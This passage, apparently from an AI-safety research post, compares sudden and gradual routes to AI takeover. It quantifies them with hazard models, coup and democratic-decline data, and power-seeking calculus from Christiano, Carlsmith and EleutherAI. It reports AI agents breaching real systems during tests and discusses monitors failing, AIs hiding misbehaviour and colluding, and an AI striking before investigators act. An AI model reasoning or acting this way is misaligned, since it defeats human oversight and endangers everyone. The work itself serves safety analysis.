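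Two other developers have reported break-ins during tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May.

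| Case in 2026 | Date of the act | Discovery by the developer | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August, about 8 weeks later | 24 September, 14 weeks later |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Unclear | 30 July, up to 4 months later |
| Google's Gemini test breach | May | Unclear | By about late September, up to 5 months later |

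bzh.life calls the Gemini breach the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems by itself. Anthropic's tests went back to April, so an earlier case may simply have attracted less notice. A claim to be the "first known" depends on what people have found so far.

For the same reason, the table cannot show how long discovery usually takes. It leaves out undiscovered cases, so a list drawn up in 2026 cannot include an act from that year that takes five years to find. The delays of a few months may therefore be shorter than usual.

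Detection in the Medicare case was also easier because the company that found the access was running the agent and could review its past activity. This might not be possible in a gradual capture. If an AI ran on servers that its developer did not control, the developer would have no such records, and discovery would depend on outsiders.

### A model of oversight falling behind

In August 2026, EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a mathematical model of whether oversight will keep up as AI does more of the work of building new AI. In the model, the hazard of detection can fall because checks on misbehaviour weaken as misbehaviour increases. The model does not cover AIs that gather money or political influence.

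The model divides the AI labour that goes into building AI into two pools. Uncooperative labour is work that a thorough audit, done later with better methods, would flag as misbehaviour, and that tends to produce more of the same in the next generation of systems. All other labour is cooperative. Four quantities do most of the work:

- Leakage is the share of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems.
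- Propagation is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work.
- Coverage is the share of misbehaviour that monitoring picks up. It equals *m*/(*m* + *e*), where *m* is the stock of monitoring methods and *e* is the stock of ways in which misbehaviour escapes them.
- The fix rate is how quickly developers correct the problems they have found.

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the first generation has 95 units of cooperative labour and 5 of uncooperative labour. With leakage of 6%, the cooperative pool accidentally adds 5.7 uncooperative units to the next generation, and the uncooperative pool reproduces its own 5, for a total of 10.7 uncooperative units. If developers have fixed 30% of the problems, about 7.5 units get through and the uncooperative pool grows. If they have fixed 60%, about 4.3 get through and it shrinks.

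In the full model, *e* grows because uncooperative systems add to it and because AI work becomes harder to monitor as it expands, even if no system tries to hide anything. The amount of human labour stays fixed, so its share of the total shrinks.

The uncooperative share starts at 5%. Under EleutherAI's central estimates, it passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour catches up with human labour, and eventually settles at about 25%. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it says the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

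Any one of several changes would keep the share below 10%. Leakage could be about half the central estimate, or uncooperative systems could reproduce about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones. Developers could also put about three times as much effort into monitoring, or fix known problems about six times as fast. But even an extremely high fix rate would leave the share at about 8%, because developers can only fix problems they have found. Starting with fewer uncooperative systems would not change the long-run share.

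People can observe only the misbehaviour that their monitoring catches. If the true rate is 10% and monitoring catches half of it, they see 5%. They also see 5% if the true rate is 20% and monitoring catches a quarter. The observed rate can therefore stay the same while misbehaviour rises, if monitoring catches a smaller share of it.

Observed misbehaviour is still a useful measure because a high level can justify alarm, though a low level cannot prove that all is well. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different assumptions, and 35% of the runs ended well. The share was 60% among runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's at the point when AI labour matched human labour, and 29% among runs in which it was higher. But for every run that ended well, another ended badly even though its observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely.

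The model's weaknesses make the 25% figure very uncertain. In the model, all misbehaviour passes itself on to later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. Leakage and propagation stay constant, although both would probably change, and the evidence for their values is weak. The model also leaves out cases where developers correct a cooperative system by mistake, so it understates the downsides of control.

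The model also leaves out what might happen once the uncooperative pool is large. Developers might move money from building AI to making it safe, or uncooperative systems might start to sabotage cooperative ones. EleutherAI therefore considers the model less informative when the uncooperative share is above 10%. The model's central result is in that range, so the finding that the share could pass 10% deserves more weight than the predicted level at which it settles.

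Anthropic's published reports on its AI systems give some support to one of the model's predictions, that newer audit methods should find more misbehaviour in an old system than earlier methods did. An act that escapes notice today might therefore come to light years later, but only if someone has kept the old system and a record of what it did. EleutherAI recommends keeping both.

### Who understands more

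In *What failure looks like*, Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking AI to an immune system. He argues that they work only while the suppressor has some "epistemic advantage" over the influence-seeker, meaning that it understands the situation better. An AI that could outthink the people and systems watching it could avoid detection altogether, and might even turn those systems to its own use.

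Using AI to monitor other AI does not remove the problem. If influence-seeking systems became more sophisticated than people, only automated checks could keep up with them. But developers would train the checking systems in much the same way, so those systems might come to seek influence too. The hazard rate, or the chance of exposure in a given period, would then fall as the AI became more dangerous.

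The argument is strongest if the watcher and the AI are competing on intelligence alone. But a watcher can also know more because it has better access. An accountant who is less clever than a fraudster can still catch him by asking the bank for its copy of the statements. A developer can ask a model the same question a thousand times, and the hypothetical regulator could compare the AI's decisions with those caseworkers made on a random sample of cases. These advantages might survive a large gap in ability, but people would lose them if a model escaped or if a regulator let the AI choose the sample.

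Christiano describes a point beyond which suppression stops working, but in EleutherAI's model the loss of oversight is usually gradual. Uncooperative systems have to operate for a while before they can weaken the monitoring, and the monitoring detects some of what they do during that time. If that is right, people would usually get a warning, but it might be a rise of only a few percentage points in a figure that better audits could also raise.

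## How the chances of success compare

A slow plan can fail even if nobody discovers it. The developer may replace the AI, the AI's companies may go bankrupt in a bad year, or a rival may overtake them. Unlike a sudden takeover, which has to work only once, a slow plan has to avoid all of these for as long as it runs.

### A model of the slow route

If the dangers are independent, their hazard rates add up. A plan that faces a 1% yearly hazard from exposure and 2% from replacement has a total hazard of 3% a year. With a total hazard of *h* and *T* years to go, the chance of lasting to the end is

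e^(−*hT*).

In the simplest version of the model, the slow route succeeds whenever it lasts that long.

According to the share equation, an AI that starts with one millionth of the world's wealth reaches 10% in about 12 years (*T* = 11.6) if the growth gap is 100 percentage points, and in about 58 years (*T* = 58.1) if the gap is 20 points. The hazard rates in the table are invented.

| Total hazard per year | Chance of lasting 12 years | Chance of lasting 58 years |
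|---|---|---|
| 3% | 71% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 31% | 0.3% |

The sudden takeover in the earlier example had six steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and so a 53% chance overall. The slow route beats that in only one of the four cases. The two routes are level when

*h* = −ln(0.531) / *T*,

which is about 5.4% a year for the 12-year plan and 1.1% a year for the 58-year plan.

A hazard of 10% a year is low for an AI that its developer can still replace. At the retirement rate of 0.75 a year for commercial models, the chance of lasting 12 years would be about one in 6,000. If nearly all successors carried on the plan, replacement might contribute only 2% a year. With the invented 5% a year for exposure, the total is 7%, and the plan would last 12 years about 44% of the time and 58 years less than 2% of the time. The sudden attempt has a better chance of success in both cases.

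The simple model overstates the slow route's chance of success because it assumes that the AI keeps its growth gap throughout and that 10% of the world's wealth is enough for control. If *G* is the chance that both assumptions hold, the slow route's chance of success is *G* × e^(−*hT*). If *G* is 75%, the best case in the table falls from 71% to 53%, which is no better than a sudden attempt. If *G* is below 53%, the slow route is worse than a sudden attempt even if nothing threatens the plan.

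But a constant hazard rate may overstate the risk. If the total hazard started at 5% a year and fell by a tenth of its value each year, like one of the earlier exposure hazards, even the 58-year plan would have about a 60% chance of lasting to the end. Leaving *G* aside, the slow route beats a 53% chance only if its cumulative hazard stays below about 0.63, whatever order the risks come in.

### Which guesses decide the ranking

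The 53% is as much a guess as the hazard rates. The next table varies the chance of each step and shows the hazard rate at which the two routes would be equally likely to succeed.

| Chance that each of the six steps works | Sudden takeover succeeds | Break-even hazard, 12 years | Break-even hazard, 58 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 11.5% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 90% | 53% | 5.4% a year | 1.1% a year |
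| 95% | 74% | 2.6% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 99% (two independent methods, each 90%) | 94% | 0.5% a year | 0.1% a year |

At a hazard of 3% a year, the 12-year plan is better than a sudden attempt if each step of the sudden attempt has a 90% chance of success, and worse if each has a 95% chance. Nobody can estimate the chance of disabling a country's military communications to within five percentage points, so the model can't be used to rank the routes for an AI in this range.

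The comparison is clearer for weak AIs. If each step had only a 30% chance of working, a sudden takeover would succeed about 0.07% of the time. In the simple model, even the worst slow plan would have a 0.3% chance, four times as high. But a weak AI would probably also struggle to stay ahead of its competitors, so its real chance might be close to zero with either approach.

The growth gap matters most for the slow route because it sets *T*, which multiplies every hazard. At a total hazard of 10% a year, widening the gap from 20 points to 100 raises the chance of success about a hundredfold. But no AI has yet sustained a growth gap in the real economy. The retirement rate is the only input that comes from data on real AI systems, and it describes models that their developers can withdraw at will.

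### How often coups succeed

Political scientists have counted how often fast and slow attempts to take power succeed. A coup is the obvious counterpart to a sudden takeover. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed because it removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three.

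Of 457 coup attempts, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The rate varied by region and period. A third of the 12 attempts in Europe succeeded, as did 56% of the 59 in Asia and two-thirds of the 18 worldwide from 2003 onwards. These figures may change. In August 2026, the web page for Powell and Thyne's data listed a new attempt in Niger and carried a notice that larger updates would bring substantial changes.

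The seven-day rule makes success easy to check, but it counts a general who loses power on the eighth day as successful, whereas an AI takeover requires lasting control.

Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never led to an open move, noting that newspapers often miss real plots and that governments invent others to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, includes such plots and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. The 41% could be too low because some of the conspiracies may be invented, or too high because the count misses plotters who gave up before anyone noticed.

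*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* explains that plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death, so they are unlikely to act without some assurance of success. The 50% success rate therefore describes attempts that looked promising to the plotters, and a randomly chosen group of officers would not necessarily have an even chance.

### How often democratic decline succeeds

The closest human counterpart to gradual capture is the erosion of a democracy by its elected leaders. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) looked for episodes of decline from 1900 to 2019 using an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. An episode starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in a year and counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends in breakdown if the country becomes a closed autocracy, or if it remains an electoral autocracy through at least one election or for five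 years. An electoral autocracy holds elections, but they are not free and fair.

They found 96 episodes, of which 84 had finished. Democracy broke down in 65 of those 84 (77%) and survived in the other 19. The democratic part of an episode lasted 4.7 years on average.

The 77% applies only to declines that were already well under way, so it is not an aspiring autocrat's chance of success. If courts stop a leader after the index has fallen by 0.05, the attempt never enters the data. Episodes began in only about 2% of the country-years in which a democracy could have started to decline, and nobody knows how many leaders made attempts in the other 98%. A comparable figure for gradual capture would include only AIs that already had a firm hold on several institutions.

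Many of the breakdowns did not last either. The V-Dem Institute, which produces the index, published *U-turns* in January 2025 with data up to 2023. *U-turns* found that democracy broke down in roughly 80% of declines, but that 46% of all declines that began in democracies ended in recovery. That leaves roughly a third in which an autocracy replaced a democracy and lasted, although unfinished episodes make the figure uncertain.

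Most of the democracies that recovered halted and reversed their decline within about five years of its start. According to V-Dem, no democracy has returned to its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years, except possibly Bolivia, where the outcome was still unknown. This fits the idea that a slow seizure of power becomes very hard to undo after a certain point. But a decline may last more than ten years because the leader was unusually strong from the beginning, so delay may not be the only reason these democracies failed to recover.

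Estimates of recovery also depend on how researchers count. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, found that only four of the 25 countries with episodes of democratic decline since 1990 had reversed it. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, calculated that 70% of declines over the previous 30 years had turned around. Their count includes declines that began in autocracies and does not require a full recovery.

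A reversal of democratic decline can be temporary. Nord and colleagues open with Zambia, where the opposition unexpectedly won the 2021 election after years of decline. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* cites Zambia to show how fragile recoveries can be, and Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem has reclassified the country as an electoral autocracy.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

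| Record | What enters the data | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coups, 1950–2010 | An open, illegal attempt by insiders to remove the chief executive | Holding power for seven days | 50% |
| Coups and conspiracies, 1945–early 2026 | The same kind of event under a different definition, plus known plots | Carrying out the coup | 41% |
| Democratic decline, 1900–2019 | A fall of at least 0.10 in the democracy index | Breakdown of democracy | 77% |
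| Democratic decline, 1900–2023 | The same | Breakdown with no later recovery | Roughly a third |

The first row can't be fairly compared with the third or fourth, because the coup figure covers only the first week and the figures for decline leave out attempts that failed early. Depending on which comparison is used, the slow route would seem to work better (third row) or worse (fourth row). A proper comparison would require following every attempt of either kind from its first step and checking who held power ten years later.

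The datasets also overlap. According to *Walking the Talk*, most twentieth-century declines of democracy began with unconstitutional changes such as military coups, foreign interventions or seizures of extra power by sitting leaders. A coup that ended a democracy in the 1960s could therefore count as a success in each dataset, so the figures for decline cover both fast and slow routes.

Applying either record to AI is harder still. Coup plotters usually command soldiers before they start, and elected leaders already control ministries and the police. An AI running a few companies controls none of these. Human leaders also take over only one country, and no developer can retrain them. An AI does have some advantages, since it can run many copies of itself and does not grow old.

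Still, the human cases suggest that the model may overstate how long the slow route takes. Episodes of democratic decline lasted 4.7 years on average, far less than 12 or 58 years, although that average includes episodes that democracy survived and those that began with coups. Elected leaders and coup plotters both start inside the state, which probably saves them time. If an AI could gain control in 4.7 years, the slow route would have the same 53% chance of success as the sudden attempt at a hazard of about 13% a year, instead of 5.4%. An AI that already wrote a government's rules and audited its decisions might be able to gain control that quickly, without ever owning 10% of the world's wealth.

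### Which route an AI would choose

An AI's choice would depend on more than its chance of success. In the second essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith compares an AI's best option for seeking power with its best alternative to seeking power. He asks how much the AI wants the power (its ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (its inhibition), how bad it would find a failed attempt (its failure aversion) and how satisfied it would be without trying.

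He illustrates this with an employee who thinks she has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company. If she succeeds, she will have to abandon her normal life and live under another name. She also dislikes lying and stealing, fears getting caught and may be happy in her job.

A simple formula can express the comparison. As in Barnett's argument, let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the value of control and *L* the value of carrying on lawfully. Let *I* be the cost to the AI of doing things it dislikes on the way to success, and *F* the cost of failure. Seeking power makes sense when

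*p* × (*V* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *L*.

Suppose the employee values the money at 100, her job at 10 and failure at −80, and her dislike of lying and stealing reduces the value of a successful theft by 20, to 80. With a 50% chance of success, attempting the theft is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 80 = 0 to her, so she keeps her job. If she valued failure at −10 instead, the attempt would be worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 10 = 35, and she would try it.

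The next table applies the formula to five imaginary AIs. Each has a 53% chance of success with a sudden takeover and a 71% chance with the 12-year plan. Unless the first column lists an exception, the AI has no inhibitions and values control at 100, failure at −20, and lawful work at 10. All these values are invented.

| AI | Value of sudden takeover | Value of 12-year plan | Value of lawful work | Choice |
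|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values control in 12 years as much as control today | 44 | 65 | 10 | 12-year plan |
| Values control in 12 years half as much | 44 | 30 | 10 | Sudden takeover |
| Considers failure ten times as bad | −41 | 13 | 10 | 12-year plan, narrowly |
| Strongly dislikes violence (a cost of 80 for the sudden route) | 1 | 65 | 10 | 12-year plan |
| Values lawful work at 70 | 44 | 65 | 70 | Neither |

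The 12-year plan is always more likely to succeed than the other plan, but two of the five AIs reject it. The impatient AI prefers a smaller chance of control now to a larger chance later. The contented AI already has most of what it wants and would risk losing that by seeking power.

Patience is probably the hardest of these qualities to predict. Carlsmith expects many of the tasks people give AIs to be short, but people may also want an AI to help a company grow over five years or to manage a retirement portfolio. Such jobs would put an AI in charge of money and reward attention to distant results. A long horizon could also arise by accident. An AI trained to be harmless, for example, might come to care about preventing harm centuries from now.

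A slow plan also depends more on an AI's ability to stick to a decision. Carlsmith includes this ability among his basic conditions for power-seeking. An AI carrying out a strike has to stay committed for perhaps a week, while a 12-year plan would require thousands of copies doing different jobs to keep choosing the plan over whatever else they had come to care about.

Safety measures could also push an AI from one route to the other. Carlsmith distinguishes between shaping an AI's motivations and shaping its options, and points out that societies do both to prevent crime, by teaching children that theft is wrong and by making it difficult. Training an AI to avoid violence and hacking would mainly make a sudden takeover less attractive. In the table, it cuts the value of that route from 44 to 1 but doesn't change the value of the 12-year plan, because such training would penalise little of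 what is involved in buying companies and advising ministers. Random checks on an AI's decisions would do more against the slow route. If a developer relied on only one kind of measure, the AI might still attempt a takeover by the other route.

### Accumulating first and striking later

An AI could combine the two routes by quietly gathering money and influence for a few years and then using them in a sudden seizure. Nick Bostrom described a plan of this kind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the AI hides its preparations and aims until it is strong enough to act openly.

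Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI prepares for five years, and that its extra money and contacts raise each of the six steps' chance of success from 90% to 97%. The strike would then succeed about 83% of the time, but the AI would first have to last the five years.

| Plan | Total hazard of 3% a year | Total hazard of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 53% | 53% |
| Prepare for five years, then strike | 72% | 51% |
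| Accumulate for 12 years | 71% | 31% |

At either hazard rate, the mixed plan does about as well as the better of the other two, which would appeal to an AI that did not know how large its risks were. This result depends on how much five years of preparation helps. If preparation raised each step's chance of success only to 93%, the mixed plan's chances would fall to 56% and 39% at the two rates.

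Coups are more like gradual capture than like a sudden attack without preparation. An officer who seizes the presidential palace may have spent twenty years lawfully gaining promotions and loyal subordinates. The success rate of about 50% for coups measures how often the open seizure of power works once this preparation is complete.

The drawback of the mixed plan is that it brings back the single point of failure. During the five quiet years, the AI can lose companies and allies one at a time and carry on, but on the night of the strike, all six steps have to work. If the strike fails, which has a 17% chance of happening, people learn the AI's goals and can use the failed attempt to trace what it owns, putting everything it accumulated at risk at once. The AI could spend some of its wealth on backup methods for each step, but these would involve more people and systems that might expose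 the plan.

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes a version in which no AI has to plan the accumulation, because people put AI systems in charge of factories, data centres, investment firms and most computer code, and use AI systems to watch over other AI systems. Christiano notes that if AI's economic impact doubled every year, it would soon grow from billions of dollars to trillions. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about ten years.

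In this world, an AI that misbehaves alone achieves nothing, because the others stop or report it. Attempting a takeover makes sense for an AI only if it expects the others to join in. Christiano compares this to a revolt or coup, which has two stable outcomes. Everybody obeys or everybody rebels, in each case because everybody else is doing the same.

Suppose there are 100 AIs and a takeover needs 60 of them. An AI that expects 20 to rebel will stay loyal. If a war then weakens human control so much that 15 would be enough, an AI with the same expectation has a reason to join. Even without such a shock, a few AIs behaving strangely might persuade others that humans are already losing control. Christiano put the probability of such outcomes in the tens of percent.

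Christiano also explains why small failures might not give enough warning. Developers who catch an AI misbehaving will train it not to do so again. The AI might learn to behave well, or it might learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people would catch and correct. In the second case, it would wait until it could attempt a takeover too large for anyone to reverse. Christiano did not know which of the two training would produce.

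The mixed plan also gives investigators who uncover a slow plan a reason to be careful. An AI that expects to keep accumulating has little need to risk a strike. But if it learns that investigators are about to freeze its accounts, waiting becomes much less likely to succeed, and a strike that looked too risky the day before may become its best option. Investigators would therefore be safer cutting off the AI's access to money and computing power before it could learn of the inquiry, but this would be difficult in an institution that used the same AI to read its mail.
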